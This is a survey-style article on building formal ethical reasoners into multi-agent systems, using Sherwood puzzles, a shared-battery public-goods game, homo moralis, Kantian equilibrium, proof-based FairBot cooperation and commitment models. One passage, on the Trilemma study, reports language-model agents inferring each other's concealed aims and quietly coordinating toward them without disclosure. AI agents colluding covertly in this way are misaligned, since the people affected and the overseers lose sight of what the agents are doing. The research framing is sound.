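# Building a formal ethical reasoner into a multi-agent system: cooperation and collective intelligence

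## What a formal ethical reasoner is and why put one in a group of agents

A formal ethical reasoner is a computer program that represents values, rules and principles explicitly and derives from them which actions an agent may take, must take or should prefer. Such programs are part of machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy in which researchers try to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways. Most of these researchers have studied one machine facing one decision. A smaller group has put ethical reasoners into multi-agent systems, where several programs or robots make their own decisions and affect one another. Each agent then has to take into account other agents that may follow different rules or none at all.

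### Agents, norms and explicit ethics

In the textbook sense, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) defines a multi-agent system as a set of agents that interact in a shared environment and may build or join an organisation. The roadmap came out of ETHICAA, a French research project that is the source of much of the subject's vocabulary.

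Many multi-agent systems regulate conduct through norms, which are explicit obligations, permissions or prohibitions addressed to agents. An agent can break a norm, but not a hard-wired limit. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) argues that a norm's importance shows when someone breaks it. In its example, people normally keep to the speed limit, but everyone accepts that a man driving his partner to hospital to give birth will exceed it. A moral rule instead classifies an action, or the value the action promotes, as good or bad in a given situation, without prescribing what the agent should do.

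The ETHICAA reasoner extends a standard design, the belief-desire-intention agent. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are the states it would like to bring about, and intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing. A household battery agent might believe that tomorrow will be cloudy, desire both a full reserve and a low bill, and intend to keep its charge. The agent stores each of these as a separate item in memory, so a programmer can trace an action back to the belief and desire behind it.

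*Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018) adds two components to this design. A "theory of the good" contains moral values and moral rules. A "theory of the right" contains ethical principles and an order of preference among them. Each principle is a test that combines what is possible, desired and moral to determine whether an action is right. The project calls the whole procedure the ethical judgment process.

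Their toy example is an agent named Robin Hood. Under its moral rules, taxing or stealing from the poor is immoral and giving to the poor is moral. It desires to court Marian and to give to the poor. Its one principle is that an action is right if it is possible, desired and moral under at least one rule. When the agent meets a poor peasant and Marian, it derives that giving to the peasant is right. Courting Marian breaks no rule, but it fails the test because no rule classes it as moral. If the agent fails to perceive that the peasant is poor, neither action passes and it faces a dilemma, even though its rules and principle have not changed.

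How does such a program differ from a machine that simply behaves well? The philosopher James Moor drew the distinction that most later authors use. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, separates four kinds of ethical agent:

- Ethical impact agents have actions with ethical consequences, intended or not. A computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is enough.
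- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Cash machines that must pay out the right amount are one case, and aircraft with ground-proximity warnings are another.
- Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about varied situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase they act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics".
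- Full ethical agents can also have consciousness, intentionality and free will ascribed to them, as normal adult humans do.

A formal ethical reasoner is meant to be an explicit ethical agent, though Moor concedes that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. He allows that a neural network might acquire explicit ethics through training. But in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a 2009 version for general readers, he guessed that old-fashioned programming with a large script might be the best way to do it.

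Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that the categories are coherent. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that Moor never defines a moral agent, and that it is debatable whether an autopilot is an agent at all. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that weak versions of machine ethics risk counting as "having an ethics" something that involves no reflection, while strong versions may describe nothing that currently exists. These objections have force against the term "moral agent", but much less against "formal ethical reasoner", which is defined only by how a program stores its rules and reaches its conclusions.

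The practical case for explicit ethics is stronger in a group. Boissier and colleagues point out that an agent that computes the course of action with the highest expected reward can explain a decision only by saying that it maximises the reward. This gives other agents little basis for deciding whether to trust it. An agent with written rules can justify what it did, and others can check the justification against their own ethics. However, hand-written ethics are brittle because they cover only the situations their designers foresaw, and Moor thought that computers' lack of common sense was probably the most serious objection to the whole project.

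### What changes when there are several agents

Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues write in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* that "ethics is inherently a multiagent concern", and complain that work on individual agents dominates the research. In the ETHICAA roadmap, Boissier and colleagues reached a similar view by going through cases, from driverless cars to diabetes monitors. In each case, they found an ethical issue only where another agent was present or had a stake in the objects involved.

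To illustrate the difference, suppose four households each have an agent that manages a home battery. Every evening each agent has one spare unit of power and either keeps it or contributes it to a pool. Pooled power is worth more, perhaps because a large store can release it at the best hour, so the system multiplies contributions by 1.6 and splits the result equally among all four households, whether or not they contributed. With *k* contributors, each household receives 1.6*k*/4 = 0.4*k* from the pool. A contributor ends the evening with 0.4*k* and a non-contributor with 1 + 0.4*k*.

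| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | – | 6.4 |

An agent that contributes gives up one unit and gets 0.4 back, so it loses 0.6 whatever the others do. Its contribution also gives 0.4 to each of the three neighbours, so the group as a whole gains 0.6. If every agent pursues its own advantage, none contributes and each household gets 1.0, but if all four contributed, each would get 1.6. A lone free-rider does best, with 2.2, while the other three get 1.2. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. Cooperating means accepting a loss or giving up an advantage to achieve a joint result.

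Suppose one household has a medical device that needs a full unit overnight, and its agent has a moral rule to keep the device running. If at least two neighbours contribute, the agent can contribute too and still receive 1.2. If only one neighbour contributes, the agent would receive only 0.8 by contributing, and the device would stop. The rule is the same in both cases, but the right action depends on what the neighbours do, which the agent may have to predict.

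The agent also cannot assume that its neighbours share its ethics. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) points out that even an agent guaranteed to take moral values into account will have to work with agents that hold other ethical preferences or ignore ethics altogether. A designer who controls only one of the four batteries cannot install the same rules in the others, so has to prepare it to work with agents whose ethics are unknown.

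Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Suppose the household with the device contributes alone, receives 0.4 and loses power. Each neighbour withheld 0.4 from it, but no single neighbour could have prevented the failure, since one more contribution would have brought it only to 0.8. Errors can also spread through a group. Dignum and Dignum describe agents that build on another agent's unwanted action, so the user notices only many steps later and has to work out what to undo. According to the ETHICAA roadmap, an artificial agent makes no free decisions and so bears no responsibility, and whether it acts ethically depends on competent design, modelling, programming and testing. This view leaves the blame with people but doesn't settle how to divide it among the four people who each programmed one battery.

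### Individual and collective ethics

ETHICAA responded to these difficulties by defining ethics at two levels. Individual ethics consists of the theories of the good and the right embedded in one agent, which it uses to judge behaviour. Collective ethics is a set of moral rules and ethical principles that guides the joint actions of agents in a group, whether a temporary coalition or a lasting organisation. An organisation can write down its collective ethics, as when a team of emergency robots adopts a medical code of conduct. Otherwise, the group can merge its members' individual ethics, by a defined procedure or through repeated interaction.

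Boissier and colleagues distinguish three tasks at both levels: construction, usage and revision. They work through these tasks using puzzles about more characters from Sherwood.

Construction includes both writing an ethics and modeling another agent's ethics. Little John's rules forbid stealing from the poor, while Friar Tuck's forbid stealing from anyone. If Little John counts how often the friar complies with Little John's rule over a long time, he can confirm that the friar never robs the poor, but he won't learn that the friar's rule is broader. Observation still matters because agents in an open system cannot count on others to declare their rules.

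Usage means acting on an ethics and applying it to others. When Little John robs a rich agent, Friar Tuck can infer that Little John's rules differ from his own. Robin Hood and Little John then form an organisation, the Merry Men, to rob the rich together, while the Sheriff of Nottingham's allies form another to enforce the ban on all theft. A member whose ethics conflicts with the organisation's must decide which to follow, and the organisation must decide how to react when a member violates its ethics.

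Revision concerns change over time. If Friar Tuck joins the Merry Men, should his ban on theft gain an exception? The Sheriff may lower his opinion of the friar when he learns that he has joined, without having seen him do anything new. Little John becomes rich when he robs someone, but Robin Hood would be wrong to treat him as a rich agent immediately, because Little John's ethics will lead him to give the money away. ETHICAA poses many of these as open questions. A system with only fixed rules would avoid several of them, but it could not learn that it had misjudged another agent.

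### Ethical conduct, cooperation and group performance

It is tempting to suppose that ethical agents will cooperate and that cooperating agents will make a capable group. Both steps can fail.

A cartel is a clear example of cooperation without ethics. The four battery agents could form one by withholding power from the rest of the street until the price rises, which would raise the value of their pool. All four would contribute and each would get 1.6, but their neighbours would pay more. A test that looked only at contributions would give the group a perfect score. The ETHICAA roadmap gives a subtler example from file-sharing networks, where designers use reputation scores to discourage users from downloading without uploading. An agent can raise its score by sharing the most popular files, some of which are pirated films.

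Agents can also behave ethically and still fail to cooperate. Suppose each battery agent is honest and follows the rule "contribute if you expect at least two others to". If all four expect the others to contribute, they all contribute and the group total is 6.4. If all four expect the others to hold back, nobody contributes and the total is 4.0. No agent lies or breaks its rule in either case, but the agents lack a way to coordinate their expectations.

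Something similar has happened among agents built on language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Trilemma* (2026) examines agents that have to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing their task. Two of them act for data scientists, Alice and Carol, who each want to avoid working with a colleague, Bob. In two of the four runs where the agents had not discussed this shared wish beforehand, they inferred each other's aim from moves on the task board and in the message channel, and worked together towards it. Carol's agent signalled that a constraint existed without revealing what it was. In the other two runs, neither agent disclosed anything or acted on the possibility that the other wanted the same outcome. Four runs are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that discretion, often a virtue in an assistant, can hide a common interest.

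Collective intelligence is a separate matter again. It means a group's measured ability to solve problems or judge correctly, compared with that of its members alone. Dignum and Dignum describe a delivery system in which agents representing trucks bid for packages. Each agent works out what a delivery would cost on its truck's current route, and the lowest bidder gets the job. They call the arrangement robust and efficient. It requires no moral rules or sacrifice from any truck, because the auction is designed to allocate packages well when each agent pursues its own interest. Conversely, four battery agents that contribute every evening may all rely on the same bad weather forecast and plan the next day worse than one well-informed agent would.

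### How mature the field is

In 2007 Moor called an explicit ethical robot "futuristic". By 2020 Tolmeijer and colleagues had found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, most of them general proposals with no specific domain of use. Over half of the papers included no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few worked scenarios. Researchers rarely published their code, and the field had no benchmarks for checking whether a system worked correctly. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports no consensus on how to implement ethics, how to validate an implementation or which ethics to implement. This early work consists mainly of designs and small demonstrations. It shows that programmers can build such reasoners but gives little evidence of how well the reasoners work outside the examples their designers chose.

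Newer work mixes explicit reasoning with learning. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes that teaching an agent ethics through numerical rewards tends to commit it to judging actions by their consequences alone. The agent it proposes learns its task from rewards but takes moral guidance from a separate ethics module with a reasoning unit. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) pairs language-model agents in multi-round negotiations. One agent receives an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism, Rawlsian justice or care ethics, sometimes with policy documents to consult, and the other either gets no guidance or is deliberately biased. The guided agent meets only half the definition of a formal ethical reasoner. Its principles are explicit text, but a language model interprets them, and nobody can guarantee that they will yield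 the same conclusion twice.

Language-model agents nevertheless create a practical reason to use the older research, because they act for different people in shared environments. Dignum and Dignum found in 2025 that most of these systems lacked explicit norms, reputation records and voting procedures, all of which multi-agent researchers had studied for decades. They also rated the agents' modelling of other minds "very rudimentary", though that judgement already looks dated given the two successful pairs in *Trilemma*. They propose starting with a traditional agent that has explicit goals and giving particular parts of the work to a language model. The agent would then check that each result is the one it expected.

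## Choosing principles that sustain cooperation

The four household agents in the shared-battery example can cooperate without any ethics if they interact every evening and give enough weight to the future. One way is to follow grim trigger, a strategy in which an agent contributes until somebody fails to, then never contributes again. Suppose all four agents follow it and each values only its own household's power. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent gives to tomorrow's power relative to today's.

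An agent that always contributes gets 1.6 every evening, which is worth 1.6/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that holds back gets 2.2 once and 1.0 on every later evening, which is worth 2.2 + δ/(1 − δ). Contributing is at least as good when

1.6/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.2 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 1.6 ≥ 2.2 − 1.2δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. The threat behind the strategy is credible because an agent that keeps contributing after the others have stopped gets only 0.4.

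An ethical reasoner has to add something to this baseline. It can do so, for example, in one-off encounters, where a defector has no future cooperation to lose, or when agents can't reliably see what the others did. Suppose the group notices a missing unit only with probability *q*. A defector gains 0.6 tonight and, with probability *q*, loses 0.6 on every later evening, so the required discount factor rises to 1/(1 + *q*). That is about 0.67 if half of all defections go unnoticed and 0.8 if three-quarters do.

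Self-interest also does not determine which equilibrium the group reaches. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that no agent can gain by abandoning on its own. If nobody ever contributes, no single agent gains by starting, however patient it is. Kuipers (2016), in *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, treats morality as a set of principles for escaping bad equilibria like this one. His simplest example is an agreement to drive on the right, which makes everyone's journey faster and safer than if each driver picked a side.

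### Four principles on a single evening

Now suppose the agents meet only once and choose at the same time. The table shows what an agent does under each principle, depending on how many of the other three contribute. The last row is a conditional duty, discussed below as a response to exploitation.

| Principle | 0 others | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
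| Utilitarian | contributes | contributes | contributes | contributes |
| Universaliser | contributes | contributes | contributes | contributes |
| Maximin | keeps | contributes | contributes | contributes |
| Fixed duty | contributes | contributes | contributes | contributes |
| Conditional duty | keeps | keeps | contributes | contributes |

A utilitarian agent maximises the group's total. Every contribution raises that total by 0.6, so the agent contributes even when no other agent does. It then ends with 0.4, while each neighbour gets 1.4.

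A universaliser asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Each household gets 1.6 if all contribute and 1.0 if none do, so the universaliser contributes. It doesn't need to predict what its neighbours will actually do, because it compares only these two cases.

The utilitarian and the universaliser agree here only because every extra unit is equally useful. If the pool could store only three units and lost a fourth, a utilitarian that expected the other three agents to contribute would keep its own unit, since contributing would cut the total from 5.8 to 4.8. The universaliser would still contribute, even though its unit would be wasted, because each agent gets 1.2 if everyone contributes and 1.0 if no one does. Four utilitarians would have to agree on which of them keeps its unit.

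A maximin agent protects whoever is worst off. If nobody else contributes, everyone has 1.0, and contributing alone would push the agent's own household down to 0.4, so it keeps its unit. If one neighbour contributes, that neighbour has 0.4, and the agent can raise the minimum to 0.8 by joining in. The same holds with two or three contributors. Four maximin agents can therefore settle on everyone contributing or on nobody contributing, and the principle gives them no way to move from one to the other. A mixed group may do better, because one agent that always contributes is enough to make three maximin agents contribute as well.

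An agent with a fixed duty, "contribute your spare unit", behaves like the utilitarian in this game. But if a fault leaves only 0.9 units to share for each unit contributed, a utilitarian and a universaliser that know about the fault will stop contributing, while the agent with the fixed duty will keep wasting power until somebody rewrites the rule. The agent with the fixed duty is easy to predict, though, because its neighbours don't need to know what it believes about the pool.

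All of these results also depend on what the designer counts and for whom. A loss of 0.6 of a unit to the household with the medical device may far outweigh a gain of 1.2 units spread over three neighbours who would use it for heating. A utilitarian agent in that household would then keep its unit if it counts need, but contribute it if it counts only power. A universaliser that defines "everyone" as the four pool members would join the price-raising cartel described earlier, at the expense of the rest of the street.

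### Exploitation and conditional duties

One objection to the unconditional principles is that free-riders can exploit the agents that follow them. A lone contributor loses 0.6 every evening, and its neighbours have no reason to start contributing.

Unconditional contributors can also damage cooperation among the others. Suppose one of the four is a utilitarian and the other three are self-interested agents playing grim trigger. If the three stop contributing, each still receives 0.4 from the utilitarian's unit, so the punishment leaves them with 1.4 rather than 1.0. The discount factor they need to sustain cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If two of the four are utilitarians, the other two get 1.8 each by both withholding and only 1.6 by both contributing, so no amount of patience will make them contribute. The group total is then 5.2, compared with 6.4 for four sufficiently patient selfish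 agents. The one-evening table doesn't show this effect, because there every utilitarian adds 0.6 to the group total.

The most direct reply is a conditional duty to contribute if enough others do. The difficulty is choosing how many are enough. An agent that requires only one other contributor may end with 0.8, less than if nobody had cooperated. If it requires two, it gets at least 1.2 when it contributes, but a single free-rider can still take 2.2. Requiring all three rules out free-riding, but then one faulty battery stops the pool. Two seems the best compromise for this game, since it protects each contributor from a loss and lets the pool keep working if one agent fails.

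Such a duty still requires more than prudence. When three neighbours contribute, a selfish agent keeps its unit and gets 2.2, while an agent with the conditional duty contributes and gets 1.6. But the agent with the duty has to know what the others will do, and if all four wait for evidence that the others will contribute, nobody does. In repeated play, the agent can contribute on the first evening and then base each choice on what happened the evening before. In a single encounter, it needs some other assurance that the others will contribute.

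### Homo moralis: partly selfish, partly universalising

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull combine self-interest and universalising in a single utility function. Their agent, which Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, introduced for pairs, maximises

*u* = (1 − κ) π(*x*, *y*) + κ π(*x*, *x*).

Here π is the material payoff, *x* is the agent's own action and *y* is the other's. The first term is the agent's actual payoff, and the second is the payoff it would get if the other also chose *x*. The degree of morality κ runs from 0, where the agent is purely selfish, to 1, where it is the universaliser.

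In the battery game, let *y* stand for the actions of all three neighbours. Contributing lowers the agent's real payoff by 0.6, whatever the neighbours do. It raises the hypothetical payoff from 1.0 to 1.6, also a difference of 0.6. The net advantage of contributing is therefore

−0.6(1 − κ) + 0.6κ = 1.2κ − 0.6,

which is positive when κ is above 0.5. For larger groups, Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, use a slightly different definition, in which the agent imagines each other player switching to its own action with probability κ. The battery threshold comes out the same.

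An altruist that gives each neighbour's payoff a weight α also contributes once α exceeds 0.5, because contributing loses it 0.6 and gains its neighbours 1.2 in total. The 2017 paper uses a coordination game to distinguish altruism from morality. Players choose between norms A and B, and each gains *a* for every other player who also picks A, or *b* for every other player who also picks B, with *a* larger than *b*. If everyone follows the worse norm B, even a perfect altruist stays with it, because switching alone helps nobody. A group of *homo moralis* agents will leave B if κ exceeds *b*/*a*.

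When A is four times as good as B, an agent with κ just above 0.25 will switch to A even if nobody else does, and a selfish agent will switch once a fifth of the others have. A moral minority of about 20% can therefore start a cascade that moves the whole population. But a lone moralist may switch without starting a cascade. With six or more selfish players, the moralist is less than a fifth of the others each of them faces, so they can all stay with B. The moralist then matches nobody, and each selfish player has one fewer match.

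Morality can help or hinder cooperation in repeated games. In the repeated battery game, an agent with κ = 0.25 needs a discount factor of only one third to keep to grim trigger, compared with a half for a selfish agent. In other games, moral agents may be too kind to carry out the threat to punish defection. Take a two-player dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 6, mutual defection 2, a lone defector 10 and a lone cooperator 0. Altruists with a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 can't sustain cooperation through grim trigger, however patient they are, because they are selfish enough to be tempted to defect but too generous to keep punishing. By the paper's formulas, *homo moralis* agents have the same problem when κ is between 1/3 and 1/2, though its prose comparison wrongly suggests that they don't.

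The 2013 paper examines whether such preferences would survive competition in a large population whose members meet in random pairs. Types that earn more material payoff become more common. Each individual knows the mix of types in the population but not its partner's type, and matching may be assortative, so that individuals tend to meet others of their own type. The index of assortativity σ is the probability that a member of a very rare type meets another of its own type. *Homo moralis* with κ equal to σ is then evolutionarily stable, meaning that rare newcomers that behave differently earn less. *Evolution and Kantian morality* (Alger and Weibull, 2016) extends the result to groups of any size.

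The battery numbers show why the two quantities match. Suppose almost everyone contributes and gets 1.6. Each of a rare free-rider's three neighbours is also a free-rider with probability σ, so the rare free-rider expects 2.2 − 1.2σ. That is less than 1.6 when σ exceeds 0.5. With purely random matching, σ is zero, so the free-rider expects 2.2 and does better than the contributors.

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, found a counterexample to the theorem as published, in which a newcomer that randomises between two levels of effort earns about 3.751 while the residents earn 3.75. They repaired the theorem by restricting which newcomers it covers. More seriously, they showed that the result fails if players can use mixed strategies in equilibrium or coordinate on taking different roles, and that ordinary altruists are more stable in those cases.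 They also note that human morality extends to people with whom we have no assortment.

I think the evolutionary result matters to designers of battery agents mainly as a warning. A designer can set κ to 0.8 by editing one number, but that setting is unlikely to last if households later replace their agents with whichever earn the most and a new program rarely meets copies of itself.

### Kantian equilibrium

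John Roemer, an economist and political scientist, also starts from Kant, but he leaves agents' preferences alone and changes how they optimise (*A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, 2019). Each agent checks whether it would gain if everyone changed their actions together, rather than whether it would gain by changing its own action while the others keep theirs, as an ordinary optimiser does.

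When all players are alike, the test reduces to choosing the one action each would like everybody to take, as the universaliser does. When they differ, there is generally no single action they would all choose. Roemer (2018) defines a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium as a set of contributions where no player would like to rescale all contributions by the same factor. If a household with a large battery gives 2 units and one with a small battery gives 1, each asks whether it would prefer that both double their contributions, to 4 and 2, or halve them, to 1 and 0.5. Roemer proves that such equilibria are Pareto efficient (nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse) in games where each player's contribution always helps the others or always hurts them.

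Universal non-contribution also passes the test, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. Agents that optimise this way therefore still need a way to pick the better equilibrium.

Free-riders are again a problem, and its severity depends on a detail of the rule. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) compares two versions of the rule in a two-player public-good game. As a numerical example, suppose each unit contributed gives each player a benefit of 1, and contributing *x* units costs the giver *x*²/2. A selfish player gives 1 unit. Two selfish players net 1.5 each, while two Kantians, who give 2 units each, net 2.0 each.

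A Kantian that applies the scaling test to whole contributions gives about 1.62 units when paired with a selfish player. The Kantian ends with 1.31, while the selfish player gets 2.12, which is more than either would get if both were Kantians. In the other version, the Kantian scales only what each player gives above the selfish level. Because the selfish player gives nothing above that level, scaling doesn't change its contribution, and the Kantian has no reason to give extra. Each contributes 1 unit and gets 1.5. Two Kantians still get 2.0 each, which makes the Kantian type evolutionarily stable when players can see each other's type.

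In the battery game the selfish contribution is already zero, so the two versions are the same. Three Kantians facing one free-rider get 1.2 each and would not want to scale down, so they keep contributing. Two Kantians facing two free-riders get 0.8 each and would rather scale all contributions down to zero. The conditional duty that requires two other contributors produces the same behaviour, but the Kantian rule has no explicit threshold.

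Alger and Weibull (2016) explicitly distinguish *homo moralis* from Roemer's similar-sounding Kantian rule. *Homo moralis* is a preference, which an agent can maximise whatever the others are like, while Roemer's rule is an equilibrium concept. *Homo moralis* is easier to program into a single agent, because Roemer's test needs the whole profile of contributions, including those the agent may have to guess.

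### Agents that read each other's programs

Conditional cooperation would be much easier if an agent could check in advance what the others will do. Programs can in principle do this by reading each other's source code before they act. Game theorists call a set of such programs a program equilibrium if no player gains by submitting a different program.

The simplest case is a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and no defector can exploit them. However, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a single comment to one copy makes the other defect against it. Programs could instead simulate each other, which seems more flexible, but if each runs the other to see what it does, neither ever finishes.

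*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player social dilemma. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The proof must be in a fixed formal system, here Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

When FairBot meets FairBot, each is looking for a proof about the other, and the search seems circular. Mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, settles the matter. Suppose a formal system can prove the sentence "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some particular statement P. Then, according to the theorem, the system can prove P itself. The argument for two FairBots runs as follows:

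1. Let P be the statement "both agents cooperate".
2. If P has a proof, then there is a proof that each agent cooperates.
3. By its code, each agent cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. So if P has a proof, P is true.
4. The formal system can verify step 3 just by examining the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves P. Both agents find the proof, and both cooperate.

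The result holds even if the programs are written in different languages or use somewhat different formal systems, as long as each can establish the relevant facts.

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, no such proof exists for a defector, so FairBot defects too and the defector cannot exploit it.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their second agent, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits programs that always cooperate. They defend this by comparing such a program to a cold virus, since few people feel they owe a virus anything for not making them sicker. The comparison is less convincing when the cooperator is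 a neighbour's battery. PrudentBot would free-ride on the utilitarian agent every evening, which is wrong under many ethical theories. These agents solve a problem about cooperation, but a designer who also wants them to be ethical has to add a rule against exploiting generous agents.

The original theorem allows proofs of any length, but real programs must stop searching at some point. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study agents that do. One such agent cooperates only if it finds a proof shorter than a set limit. Two copies of it cooperate if the limit is large enough, and no opponent can exploit either of them. The researchers verified their framework in the proof-checking language Lean.

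They also ask what happens when an agent has only partial information about the other's program, such as which company made it. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could support and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs became more common.

Applying this to a street of batteries would require each household to disclose its agent's program and show that this program is the one actually running. The disclosure might reveal private facts, such as a rule about a medical device. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial and warn that the computations might be intractably long. They also leave open how to handle more than two players, or games with several good outcomes. Proofs about an agent's behavior are at least plausible for a formal ethical reasoner with a few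 dozen explicit rules, but much less so for an agent whose decisions come from a large neural network, since reading its weights doesn't yield a short argument about what it will do.

### Commitments, apologies and sanctions

Agents that cannot read each other's code can still make promises and set penalties for breaking them. *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, by Pereira and Saptawijaya, surveys evolutionary models of such promises that Pereira built with other colleagues. In these models, simple agents with fixed strategies play cooperation games, and occasionally an agent switches to a strategy that is doing better.

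In the commitment model, a player can propose a deal before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and pays a cost to arrange it. A partner that accepts and then defects owes the proposer compensation. If the partner refuses, the two don't play. The model includes two kinds of cheat. Fake committers accept the deal and defect anyway. Commitment free-riders never pay to arrange a deal, but they cooperate when somebody else proposes one and defect when nobody does.

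High enough compensation drives out the fake committers. Free-riders are harder to remove, but proposers keep an advantage over them because proposers cooperate with one another, while free-riders defect among themselves. Substantial cooperation evolved when the cost of arranging a deal was small enough relative to the benefit of cooperating, especially when proposers insisted on sharing that cost. Proposing deals also produced more cooperation than paying to punish defectors without a prior agreement.

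In the battery game, withholding always gains an agent 0.6, so a penalty above 0.6 makes contributing the better choice whatever the others do. Each household gets 0.6 more under full cooperation than under none, so the agreement is worth having only if it costs each household less than 0.6 per evening. With a penalty of 0.7 and a cost of 0.1, every household gets 1.5.

In another of these models, agents use intention recognition to estimate whether a partner is about to cooperate, based on its current signals and their past dealings with it. This also increased cooperation. Pereira and Saptawijaya suggest that agents could use intention recognition to save money by paying for a formal commitment only when the partner's intention is unclear.

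Apology deals with mistakes. Under grim trigger, one blown fuse that stops a contribution ends cooperation for good. Pereira and Saptawijaya report that allowing agents to apologise increases cooperation, both alone and combined with commitment and intention recognition. An apology has to carry a penalty, or defectors will withhold and apologise every evening. In the battery game, compensation of 0.6 would only cancel the gain from withholding. Compensation of 1.2 would fully restore what the three neighbours lost and leave the agent 0.6 worse off than if it had contributed.

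Sanctions can work without a prior agreement, but somebody has to impose them. Kuipers notes that societies spend resources on police, courts and prisons to deal with rule-breakers. If a battery agent loses 0.1 by fining a free-rider, a selfish agent will leave the fining to its neighbours, which creates a second social dilemma. An ethical reasoner could help by treating a fair share of enforcement as a duty in its own right.

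In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) treat an agent's ethics as a commitment. In their model, people choose between an AI agent that can only cooperate and one that can also defect. Some people are selfish. The others are conditional cooperators, who prefer to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate back but can't recognise one another. The restricted agent helps conditional cooperators at first, because a partner that sees it knows it will cooperate. But selfish people see it too, and defect against it. They earn more and become more common, and demand for the restricted agent eventually falls to zero.

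The outcome can change if people are allowed to refuse a partner after seeing which agent that partner uses. In one equilibrium, everyone adopts the restricted agent and refuses anyone who doesn't, so selfish people no longer earn more. Ao and Wu also find equilibria with refusal in which selfish people keep their advantage, so this outcome isn't guaranteed.

In the battery example, refusing a household would mean limiting the pool to members. If three households exclude the fourth and split the proceeds, each member still gets 1.6, while the outsider gets 1.0 instead of 2.2. The three then need a way to judge whom to admit.

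## Writing the ethics in a form a machine can reason with

Before a battery agent can follow a duty such as "contribute if at least two neighbours do", a programmer has to specify what the agent knows, which actions it could take, what makes an action good and what happens when two considerations conflict. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, split this work into four steps. These steps make up the full ethical judgment process, which the Robin Hood example simplified.

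### The four steps of a judgment

1. **Awareness.** The agent derives its current beliefs and desires from the state of the world.
2. **Evaluation.** The agent stores each action as a pair of conditions and consequences. An action is possible if the agent's beliefs satisfy the conditions. It is desired if the agent wants the action itself or one of its consequences.
3. **Goodness.** Value supports link an action in a situation to a moral value. For example, giving to a poor agent supports generosity. The agent's moral rules then yield a set of moral actions, which can include some that the agent neither wants nor is able to perform.
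4. **Rightness.** Each ethical principle returns true or false for each action. The agent then uses its order of preference among them to select the rightful action.

Suppose a battery agent desires a low bill and believes that two neighbours are contributing. It can keep its unit or contribute it, but desires only to keep it. The agent has one value support, which links contributing to fairness when at least two others also contribute, and one moral rule, which classes fairness as moral. Contributing is therefore the only moral action. The agent's first principle requires an action to be possible, desired and moral, and neither action qualifies. Its second requires an action to be possible and moral, so the agent contributes. If only one neighbour were contributing, the value support wouldn't apply and neither action would be moral. The agent would then use its third principle, which requires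 an action only to be possible and desired, and keep its unit.

Cointe and colleagues illustrate the last step with a case that Benjamin Constant used against Kant. Agent A is hiding in agent B's house from agent C, who wants to kill A. C asks B where A is, and threatens to kill B if B doesn't cooperate. B has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie, and it desires to avoid trouble with C. It can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. It knows three principles:

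- **P1:** Do an action if it is possible and at least one moral rule or desire motivates it.
- **P2:** Avoid an action if at least one moral rule forbids it.
- **P3:** Follow the doctrine of double effect. This allows an action with a bad effect only if the action itself is good or neutral, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and there is a serious enough reason to accept it.

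| Action | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | true | false | true |
| Lie | true | false | false |
| Refuse to answer | true | true | true |

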